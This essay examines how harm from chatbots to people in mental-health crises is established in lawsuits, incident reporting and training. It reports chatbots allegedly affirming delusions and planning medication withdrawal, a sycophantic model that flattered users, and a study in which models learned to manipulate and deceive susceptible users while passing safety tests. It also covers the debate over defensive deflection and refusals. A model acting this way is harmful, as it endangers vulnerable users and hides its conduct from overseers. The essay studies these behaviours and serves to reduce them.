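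OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint used selected portions of the chats. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal to protect private information. In a December 2025 update, it said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Fuller transcripts would correct selective quotation by either side.

### The 2026 suits over bipolar disorder and epilepsy

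Michael Lines's bipolar disorder is part of his claim in a suit filed on July 1, 2026. He attempted suicide in 2025 during a manic episode with religious delusions. His lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* that he had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and that it still affirmed his suspicion that he was a messianic figure. According to Deccan Chronicle's *California Man With Bipolar Disorder Says ChatGPT Fueled Delusions*, he claims that the conversations escalated the episode into a weeks-long delusion and pushed him to attempt suicide.

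This is a claim of aggravation, so Lines need not prove that ChatGPT caused his bipolar disorder. He must show that without ChatGPT's replies, the episode would have been shorter or milder, or would have passed without an attempt. His alleged disclosure makes the danger easier to foresee, but it does not establish how the mania would have developed without the replies.

Other plaintiffs describe a new illness. Darian DeCruise, a student, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a prophet and led to psychosis and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder (OECD, *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis*, 2026). An illness diagnosed after heavy chatbot use may have started developing earlier. Brooks says he had no earlier mental illness, but Hyler reports that Brooks's friends saw him smoking more cannabis and sleeping less. Both could be competing causes, though the chatbot could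 also have caused the lost sleep.

The causal chain is easier to measure in the epilepsy case. Bowen Wan, aged 31, died in February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI that October. They allege that GPT-4o designed a plan for her to stop her anti-seizure drug over about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctor. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports from their complaint that the medical examiner attributed the death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and that a test found 0.64 micrograms of the drug per millilitre of blood, below the laboratory range of 3 to 14.

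The parents have to prove two links:

chatbot's advice → stopping the drug → death.

The low blood level is good evidence that she had largely stopped taking the drug, and doctors know that withdrawal can increase seizures. Sudden death also occurs in people who take their medication, so stopping may not have caused her death. Whether the plan caused her to stop depends on whether she would have stopped without it. She had her own reason to stop, because she worried that the drug affected her speech in job interviews, and the transcript may show whether she had decided before she asked for a plan. The plan had her stop over 25 days, longer than the two-week minimum on the drug's label, so the parents' case may depend more on the lack of a doctor's supervision than on the speed.

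### The California proceedings

On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco County Superior Court judge ordered 12 suits, including those of Raine, Brooks and DeCruise, to be coordinated in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order paused all 12 until a single judge took over. Plaintiffs' lawyers alleged in the memorandum supporting the request that chatbots can worsen existing illness and contribute to new illness. Coordination will let the parties share evidence about the product and general causation, but each plaintiff will still need evidence about the history of the person harmed.

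The group has kept growing. At a hearing in July, lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In another case, lawyers for the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleged in October that he had no history of mental health problems (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The lack of such a history makes it harder to name a competing cause, but there could still be one that nobody noticed.

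The coordinated cases appear to have no trial date as of early December 2026. In April, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This approach may avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation, because a state can generally prove deception without showing that the product caused any particular person's death.

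### The Los Angeles social media verdict

The closest jury decision concerns social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman, known in court as K.G.M., who had used their apps since childhood. Meta blamed her troubles on her home life. Under California law she had to show that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, but not that it was the only or main cause. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube.

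Those percentages divide responsibility between two companies, not between the apps and her family as sources of her distress. A jury can properly find that both the apps and her family contributed, then exclude damages for any condition she would have had anyway.

The verdict makes it easier to imagine a jury finding for Dana, but it is not scientific evidence that chatbots cause suicide attempts. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) mentions a New Mexico verdict against a social media company that same month. What future jurors will hear about a plaintiff's other troubles is still disputed. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes an argument in September over whether they should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Excluding that evidence would protect the plaintiffs from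 prejudice, but it would also hide part of the course their lives were already on.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

Under Directive 2024/2853, the European Union still requires proof of causation but makes it easier to establish. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules, but a substantial update after that date can bring them under the new ones, which matters for chatbots that companies revise every few months.

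If Dana lived in the EU and used a covered chatbot, the directive would help her in three ways:

1. **Disclosure.** Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
2. **Typical harm.** If she proves a defect and her injury is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
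3. **Excessive difficulty.** If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and she shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes it.

The company can rebut each presumption. It might produce a note showing that Dana had decided on the attempt before she opened the chatbot.

The presumption about typical harm fits a battery that catches fire better than a suicidal crisis, because such a crisis is also typical of severe depression. The third presumption is more promising, since the directive's preamble gives the inner workings of AI systems as an example of complexity. How much it helps depends on what judges mean by "likely". It could help a lot in a country that normally requires near certainty, but may add little where courts already accept the balance of probabilities.

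### The case for a looser or a stricter standard

Supporters of a looser standard argue that the usual test leaves real victims unpaid and gives companies too little reason to prevent harm. Opponents reply that it would make companies pay for crises that only happened to involve their products. Both are right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a defect adds ten attempts per 1,000 users, protects nobody and brings no other attempt forward, and that each attempt is worth $1 million in damages. The defect then causes $10 million in harm in every row.

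| Baseline risk | Attempts | Strict: pay only if causation is more likely than not | Loose: pay everyone exposed | Proportional: pay each person the probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 | $11 million | $11 million | $10 million |
| 2% | 30 | $0 | $30 million | $10 million |
| 20% | 210 | $0 | $210 million | $10 million |

When the baseline risk is high, the strict rule removes the company's financial reason to fix the defect. The loose rule makes the company pay for 21 times the harm it caused, which might lead it to exclude people in crisis, including those it helps. Proportional payment gives the right total here, but it requires a reliable estimate of the relative risk, which nobody has. It would also pay the ten people who were harmed only a small fraction of their losses.

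The better reform for now is to shift the burden of missing evidence to companies before weakening the causation test. Companies hold the logs, the safety tests and the records of what changed in each model, and only they can compare millions of users. If a company won't disclose those records, a court has good reason to presume against it. If it does disclose them and the cause is still uncertain, making it pay in full would amount to finding that the chatbot changed what happened to Dana, when the court doesn't know what would have happened without it.

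## What causal link an incident report requires

An incident report can reasonably require less proof of causation than a court case, because it can start an inquiry while there is still time to protect other people. A court decides one person's case, often years after the harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for such reports, including preventing repeat harms, revealing new risks and checking whether safeguards work.

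Every reporting threshold combines a causal claim, such as "contributed to" or "led to", with wording that sets how sure the reporter has to be, such as "allegedly" or "may have". The table lists the thresholds from loosest to strictest.

| Threshold | What a report needs | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged | A source that blames the system | AI Incident Database |
| Temporally associated | Harm that followed the exposure | Vaccine safety reports |
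| May have caused or contributed | Information suggesting a possible role | US medical-device reports |
| Directly or indirectly led to | A causal link, or a likely one | OECD monitor, EU AI Act |
| Proved | A finding that the system was a cause | No general reporting scheme |

### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news stories, court filings and similar documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". The database records allegations, including those about general chatbots, without determining whether each one is true.

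To decide whether an allegation qualifies, editors ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the system, which is close to the but-for test. Applied literally, this test would exclude many people who were already at risk. Dana would be one of them, because the invented trial gave her a one-third probability of causation, so her attempt would probably have happened anyway. In practice, an editor has only the source's account, so an allegation that the replies drove her to it would probably be enough.

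The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets a stricter test. An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, such as injury to someone's health. An event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm is a hazard. The definitions cover general chatbots. The monitor takes its entries from news stories, which software gathers and language models sort into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, then summarize. People can't yet submit incidents directly, but the OECD is developing a way to do so, based on its common reporting framework.

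This sorting has no category for harm that has happened but whose cause is uncertain, and the OECD's machine-written entry on the Danish records study shows the result. The headline of the study's announcement said that chatbots "may worsen" mental illness, but the entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, says that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". According to Aarhus University, the researchers emphasise that their study documents no direct causal relationship. The university's announcement mentions suicidal ideation but no suicides. The entry also refers to legal actions, so the language model that wrote it may have merged the study with lawsuits described in the same news coverage.

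The OECD page labels the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. But anyone who counts the monitor's incidents will count this one as established harm. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, it would probably not count as an incident, because the guide classifies studies as "issues" if they report a pattern without identifying individual events.

### US medical-device reports

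Federal rules require a manufacturer to report within 30 days of learning of information that reasonably suggests its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. The manufacturer need not report if a medically qualified person could reasonably conclude from the available information that the device did not cause or contribute to the harm. The manufacturer therefore generally has to report when the device's role is uncertain, but the rules state that a report is not an admission of fault.

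The legal definition of a device depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends it for, so these rules could cover a chatbot sold to treat depression but normally do not cover a general chatbot, even if people use it for the same purpose.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health or certain other harms. *Article 73* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The provider must report no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death.

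The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test. A malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. That wording seems to include a death that the malfunction only hastened. The test compares what happened with what would have happened if the system had worked properly, rather than if there had been no system. Indirect causes count, for example when a faulty scan analysis leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The guidance excludes harm that results from unexpected use or unexpected errors by users.

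Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Either way, it would not apply to Dana's chatbot, because the Act's high-risk categories cover uses such as screening job applicants, not general conversation.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the relevant duty for general chatbots. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice supplies the details. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of 10 days for a death, including one where the company reasonably suspects a causal link, and 15 days for serious harm to mental or physical health. The company then sends updates every four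 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### California's companion chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires no causal link because companies don't have to report harm under it. From July 1, 2027, companies that offer companion chatbots must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their safety protocols. The law bars them from including anything else, so the reports cannot show what happened to the users who were referred.

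The referral count will be as hard to interpret as OpenAI's prevalence figures, since it could also rise if the company got better at noticing users in danger. If a chatbot detected no sign of Dana's despair, its company's count would not include her.

Legislative analysts have described the law's scope in different ways. In 2025, the California Legislature's *SB 243* contrasted ChatGPT with products marketed as companions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) states that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT can also be companion chatbots. The later reading fits the law better because the law defines a companion chatbot by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, not by how the company markets it.

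A law signed in September 2026 adds protections for children, most of which take effect in July 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that allow child users must let third parties report incidents concerning a child safety risk. The state's attorney general must open a complaints channel by January 2028. Neither route requires the person reporting to show what caused the harm. An earlier version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), would also have let people read other people's reports to the company.

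One part of the law comes close to requiring proof of causation. A company must tell a parent and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if it "knows" that a child died or seriously self-harmed "based on" those conversations. A company that disputes the cause could argue that it never knew. But the duty to keep the records also applies if the company has already warned a parent of an imminent threat, and the warning depends only on what the company saw at the time.

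### Dana's case under each scheme

Suppose Dana lives wherever the scheme in question applies, and that her attempt put her in hospital for two weeks.

| Scheme | Covers her chatbot? | Is her attempt reportable? | By whom and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes, once a public source alleges the chatbot's role | Anyone, with no deadline |
| OECD monitor | Yes | Only if news outlets cover it | Nobody reports it; software collects the coverage |
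| US medical-device rules | No, unless the maker intends it as treatment | If it were a device, yes, provided her injury was serious enough | The manufacturer, within 30 days |
| EU Article 73 | No | No | Nobody |
| EU Article 55 and the code | Yes, if its model has systemic risk | Yes, if the company reasonably suspects a link | The model's provider, within 15 days |
| California SB 243 | Probably | No, only the crisis referrals count | The company, once a year from July 2027 |

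If Dana had died, the code's deadline would shorten to 10 days, and her death would still be missing from the California report.

The company also has to find out about the attempt. It has her conversations but not her hospital records, and her doctors may not know that she used a chatbot. No deadline is likely to start unless Dana, her family or a lawyer contacts the company.

### Observed and expected counts

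A single report can rarely show whether the chatbot changed what happened, but many reports together can justify a proper study. US drug rules therefore define an adverse experience as any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". Investigators then test the accumulated reports for a signal that the drug may be causing harm.

One test compares the number of harms observed with the number expected if the exposure had no effect. In this invented example, 200,000 people tell a chatbot during one year that they are planning suicide. A regulator receives reports of 40 suicides within 30 days of such a conversation. The time at risk is

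200,000 × 30/365 = about 16,400 person-years.

The expected number of deaths depends on the suicide rate assumed for these people.

| Assumed suicide rate per year | Expected deaths | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|
| 9 per 100,000, as in the world population | 1.5 | 27 |
| 240 per 100,000, an invented middle value | 39 | 1.0 |
| 439 per 100,000, as in the year after self-harm | 72 | 0.55 |

The same 40 deaths can look like a disaster, a coincidence or evidence of protection. Chance matters much less here, since it would typically put the count between about 29 and 54.

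The worldwide suicide rate is clearly too low for people who have just described a suicide plan. The rate in the year after self-harm is a better guess, but it covers only people who have already harmed themselves, and it averages out the higher risk of the first month. Nobody has measured the right rate, which is the one for people who confide in a chatbot and receive no harmful replies.

The observed count is uncertain too. If only a quarter of the deaths reached the regulator, the true number was 160, and the ratio in the bottom row rises from 0.55 to 2.2. A ratio below 1 based on voluntary reports therefore can't show that a chatbot is safe. A better comparison would use linked death records for similar users of two versions of the chatbot, because the baseline risk and the chance of detecting a death would be more similar in the two groups.

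### Disproportionate reporting and publicity

When nobody knows how many people were exposed, investigators can compare the mix of reports instead. Suppose a scheme holds 200 reports about chatbot A, of which 40 mention delusions, and 900 about other chatbots, of which 60 do. The proportional reporting ratio is

(40/200) / (60/900) = 20% / 6.7% = 3.0.

Delusions account for 40 of the 200 reports about chatbot A, three times their share of the comparison reports. This ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not measure relative risk. If 400 customers then reported chatbot A for billing errors, the share would fall to 40 of 600 and the ratio to 1.0, although nobody's risk of delusions had changed. The ratio could also be high because chatbot A attracts more people who are prone to psychosis.

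Publicity can also create a signal. Suppose reports about a chatbot rise from 10 a month to 50 after television coverage of a lawsuit. If 35 of the 50 describe events from before the broadcast, most of the surge reflects people's greater willingness to report. Investigators should sort reports by the date of the harm, not the date of filing. The 15 recent events could still reflect increased reporting, so it would help to compare them with emergency visits for self-harm, which hospitals record regardless of the news. Clinical notes that mention chatbots are a weaker check because publicity affects them too.

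### A flood of coincidences or silence about harm

If timing alone were enough to require a report, there would be an enormous number of reports, because roughly 1,560 ChatGPT users would be expected to die by suicide each week even if ChatGPT had no effect. Reviewers would have little time for the few cases that revealed a new danger. Sending at-risk people's conversations to a regulator also reduces their privacy, and fear of such reports could stop some from confiding in anyone.

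A strict reporting threshold can hide a serious problem completely, just as the doubling rule can defeat every claim in court. If a chatbot caused 100 of 1,000 similar attempts, a company that reported only the cases its chatbot probably caused would report none, and nobody outside the company could compare the cases and discover the pattern.

For serious harm, missing a pattern is worse than receiving coincidental reports, because a reviewer can set those reports aside but can't investigate incidents that were never reported. The better way to limit the number of reports is to filter by facts that a company can check without deciding what caused the harm. For example, a rule could require a company to report any death or hospital-treated suicide attempt it learns of if the person discussed suicide with the chatbot in the previous seven days. The report could include the company's view of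 the cause as a separate field, along with the user's known risk factors and the model version.

### When the company judges its own causal link

Article 73 leaves the first judgement about causation to the provider, and the code's "reasonable suspicion" standard leaves it to the model's developer. A report can lead to an investigation and bad publicity, and can provide evidence for a lawsuit, so a company has reasons to find the link doubtful. A company would also find it awkward to tell a regulator that its chatbot probably caused a suicide attempt while denying this in court.

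The 15-day limit in Article 73 is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a "serious incident" is by definition one that the system led to. A company could argue that it knew of a user's attempt but not that the system had led to it, so the 15 days never began.

This discretion matters most for people who were already at risk. Dana's depression, earlier attempt and job loss each give the company a plausible reason to attribute the crisis to something other than the chatbot. If a user with no such history had a crisis after the same reply, it would be harder to attribute to other causes. Reports to the regulator would then overrepresent previously healthy people, and chatbots would appear less dangerous to vulnerable users than they are.

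Companies have the best records for judging causation, and some may report too much to avoid penalties for reporting too late. Regulators can use what companies know without relying on their conclusions about cause. They could reverse the default, as the US device rules do, by requiring a report unless someone qualified can reasonably rule out the product as a cause. They could also have independent clinicians review a random sample of the cases a company decided not to report. If the clinicians suspected a link in many of them, the regulator would know that the company's low count reflected its own judgements about cause.

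## How attributed harm feeds back into training

Although an incident report can alert a regulator, only the developer can change the model. A developer that learns of Dana's attempt would go through roughly five steps, each involving a judgement about cause.

| Step | In Dana's case | Causal judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the event | Her family writes to the company | Could the chatbot have played a part? |
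| Decide which replies mattered | 12 of that week's 600 replies agreed she was a burden | Would different replies have changed what she did? |
| Label them | Clinicians mark the 12 as bad | Do replies like these tend to harm people? |
| Train the model or add a safeguard | Training rewards replies that gently disagree | Would the new replies be better for similar users? |
| Measure again | Staff count such replies in new conversations | Did harm fall, or only the number of bad replies? |

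Companies describe similar steps. OpenAI says it defines a problem, measures it, checks the definitions with outside experts, changes the model or product, and measures again. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, considers safety concerns raised by users and third parties as well as those found by its automated detection. When its checks flag harmful replies, its safety staff may work with the training teams to update the reward model, which scores replies during training. They may also change the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before each conversation.

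A developer can act this way without establishing that the replies harmed anyone. A serious error is most likely in the middle steps, where the developer decides what to reward.

### Judging the reply or judging the outcome

Experts can label a reply as good or bad regardless of what happened to the user afterwards. A developer can instead use the outcome as the label and penalize the replies that came before a crisis.

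Clinicians judging the replies to Dana would mark the 12 that agreed with her. Training on a simple outcome label would penalize all 600, including those that urged her to call a crisis line. Over many conversations, some of these errors would average out, because harmless replies also appear before good outcomes. But a reply that the chatbot uses mainly with people in danger would keep being penalized.

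Reply labels avoid this problem, but they depend on the clinicians' beliefs about what helps. If the clinicians are wrong about a type of reply, training spreads their mistake to every user. The clinicians also need to judge each reply without knowing the outcome, since the same reply looks worse to someone who knows that the user died.

### OpenAI's October 2025 changes

The best-documented use of reply labels is the update to ChatGPT's default model that OpenAI deployed on October 3, 2025 (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). The company wrote detailed guides to sensitive conversations, describing the replies it did and did not want. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the models' replies or advised on the approach.

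OpenAI then measured the change in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Automated score, previous GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 | Estimated fall in undesired replies in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% → 97% | About 80% |

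The clinicians' ratings and the automated scores come from conversations chosen to be difficult, so they don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The automated scores measure how closely replies follow OpenAI's own guides, so a score of 97 percent doesn't mean that clinicians would approve of 97 percent of the replies. Clinicians themselves agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If they had rated half of all replies undesirable, 74 percent agreement would mean a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.48.

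### What companies have published since

In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. They address a gap, because a chatbot that starts afresh each night cannot detect a decline like Dana's. The company reported that the share of safe replies rose by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 percent when the risk became clear only across several conversations. It gave no starting rates, so a 50 percent rise could mean an increase from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90.

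A later release shows how much the final step, measuring again, depends on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable replies in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7 percent for the previous model to 90.1 percent for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, which means unacceptable replies tripled. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in experiments with live users, and it released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users were adversarial, which could exaggerate a weakness, but a live experiment can miss one that appears only in rare conversations.

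Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of test scenarios involving extended conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56 percent for Opus 4.1. When Anthropic had Opus 4.5 continue real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly, it responded appropriately in 91 percent of those about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles. In a similar test of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, it corrected course 10 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the gap to a trade-off with warmth, because it had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could sometimes find excessive.

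In Google's announcement *An update on our mental health work*, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) say that the company trained its Gemini chatbot not to reinforce false beliefs and added a one-touch connection to crisis hotlines. They give no figures for how these changes affected Gemini's replies or its users.

Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI decided to end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November 2025, with a two-hour daily limit until then. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, according to Futurism's *Scratch That*. It could do this without determining whether its chatbots had harmed any particular teenager.

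None of these announcements reports whether fewer users came to harm. Anthropic acknowledged part of the difficulty of judging harm when it announced a $5 million grant programme, launched in August 2026, for independent research on users' wellbeing. Ordinary diet advice, for example, could harm a user with a history of disordered eating, so nobody can judge the reply without knowing about the user.

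### How a naive reward teaches the wrong reply

Outcome labels can be badly misleading, even though they seem to offer what the companies' figures lack. In an invented example, a chatbot responds to people in distress either by staying to support them or by deflecting, which means giving a hotline number and changing the subject. It mostly supports people in severe distress and deflects the milder cases.

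| Reply | Severe cases | Bad outcomes | Mild cases | Bad outcomes | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and support | 800 | 64 (8%) | 200 | 2 (1%) | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) |
| Deflect | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 16 (2%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |

Supporting people leads to a lower rate of bad outcomes than deflecting in both the higher-risk and lower-risk groups. Its overall rate is still nearly twice as high, because the chatbot uses it with the people most at risk. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A system trained to avoid replies that precede bad outcomes would learn to deflect.

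The results for all 2,000 people would be:

Current mixture: 66 + 36 = 102 bad outcomes  
Always deflect: 1,000 × 10% + 1,000 × 2% = 120  
Always support: 1,000 × 8% + 1,000 × 1% = 90

Training on the overall rates would therefore cause 18 more bad outcomes, when the right change would have prevented 12. Once the chatbot used deflection with everyone, the rate for deflection would rise from 3.6 to 6 percent, so the developer might discover the mistake by measuring again, but only after the harm had happened.

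The error comes from a loose standard of attribution, which blames a reply because harm followed it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval is a third kind of label. It arrives within seconds and costs almost nothing to collect, but it doesn't measure a reply's quality or later effects.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, for which the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This gave user approval more influence, because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write replies that reward signals score highly. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

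OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings probably contributed, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. But the company had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI could not say how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and users seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. OpenAI released the model because of these results and later called that the wrong decision.

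An A/B test that assigns versions at random can measure an update's effect on approval without confounding, but not whether that approval is good for the user. Similarly, the early improvement in mood in the chatbot-warmth trial did not mean better emotional health.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

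OpenAI withdrew the update because of what the model wrote, without waiting for proof that anyone had come to harm. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let some users try models early.

The restored GPT-4o remained available until February 13, 2026. HMP Global reports that people who had used it for companionship grieved, and that some found the newer safeguards jarring. A reward based on these users' approval could have trained later models to behave more like GPT-4o again.

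### Models that learn to exploit susceptible users

Training on user approval can also teach a model to treat vulnerable people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. Some users gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged them, and others gave it when the chatbot offered sound advice.

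Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and to encourage them. It still gave the other users suitable advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in a task where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed bookings, filtering led it to talk users out of booking instead.

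The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Williams and colleagues invented both the users and their feedback, and they described the susceptible users to the model as gullible or overdependent, though further tests showed that it did not need these descriptions. They also trained on user feedback alone until the feedback scores stopped rising, whereas OpenAI combined user feedback with other signals. Still, people at high risk are a small minority of any chatbot's users, so a model could become more dangerous to them with almost no change in its average scores.

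### The dispute over defensive answers

Lawsuits also give developers feedback, and people disagree about its effect. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, law professor Miers and law student Yeh argue that companies facing liability for any conversation later linked to a suicide will choose blunt replies. Their chatbots will recite the number for 988, the US crisis line, at any sign of distress, or end the conversation. They say both responses could shame people and discourage them from confiding in anyone. Miers and Yeh suggest considering legal protection for developers similar to Section 230, the US law that shields websites from most claims over what their users post.

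Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* compares this to the period before Section 230, when a court ruling had left platforms that moderated their users' posts more exposed to liability than those that did nothing. Similarly, a company that tries to help suicidal users could face more claims than one that turns them away.

Supporters of liability reply that companies will ignore harm they don't have to pay for. One reader responded to Techdirt that a physical product that occasionally persuaded people to kill themselves would quickly be taken off the market, however useful others found it. Some circumstantial evidence supports this view. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* notes that Google updated Gemini's safeguards as claims against AI companies grew. But Google might have made the changes anyway, and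 OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update months before the Raine family sued.

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the critics' prediction in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In September 2026, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. The chatbot made a referral in every conversation, nearly always in its first reply.

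After that, the chatbots diverged. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten refusals. All but the three most persistent chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82.5 percent of their replies after a refusal. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one persisted less. So these models did not generally stop engaging with people in distress, and they became less insistent about referrals while lawsuits multiplied. But the researchers tested them through the developer interface, and consumer apps may have more defensive safeguards.

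A chatbot's persistence with referrals is a poor measure of safety on its own. The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral, but after the user refused one, they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked in 0.7 percent of its replies once the subject had changed. Chatbots that stopped referring people sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the person's source of support, which could encourage dependence. Nepal and colleagues say nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

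Safety and helpfulness need not conflict. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and refuses fewer harmless ones.

The critics are still right that if courts find fault only in what a chatbot wrote, companies have a reason to deflect people even when support would prevent more harm. A long supportive conversation leaves hundreds of replies for a lawyer to search, while a deflected user's transcript may end with a hotline number. But a broad legal shield would also protect a company that ignored replies like those telling Dana she was a burden. Courts would do better to treat needless abandonment as a possible defect too, and to compare both supportive and deflecting replies with a safer alternative.

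### How referrals and refusals affect people

There is little evidence about the people who receive these replies. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Both groups rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals, both close to the midpoint of 4. The two groups together expected the effect to be worse within the first hours (3.49) than over days or longer (4.07).

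These ratings fit the idea that a refusal hurts at first and may help later, but they are opinions. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal when seeking support, and the examples came mostly from complaints online. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) proposes the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress of being refused by a chatbot that had seemed caring. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how often it leads to a crisis.

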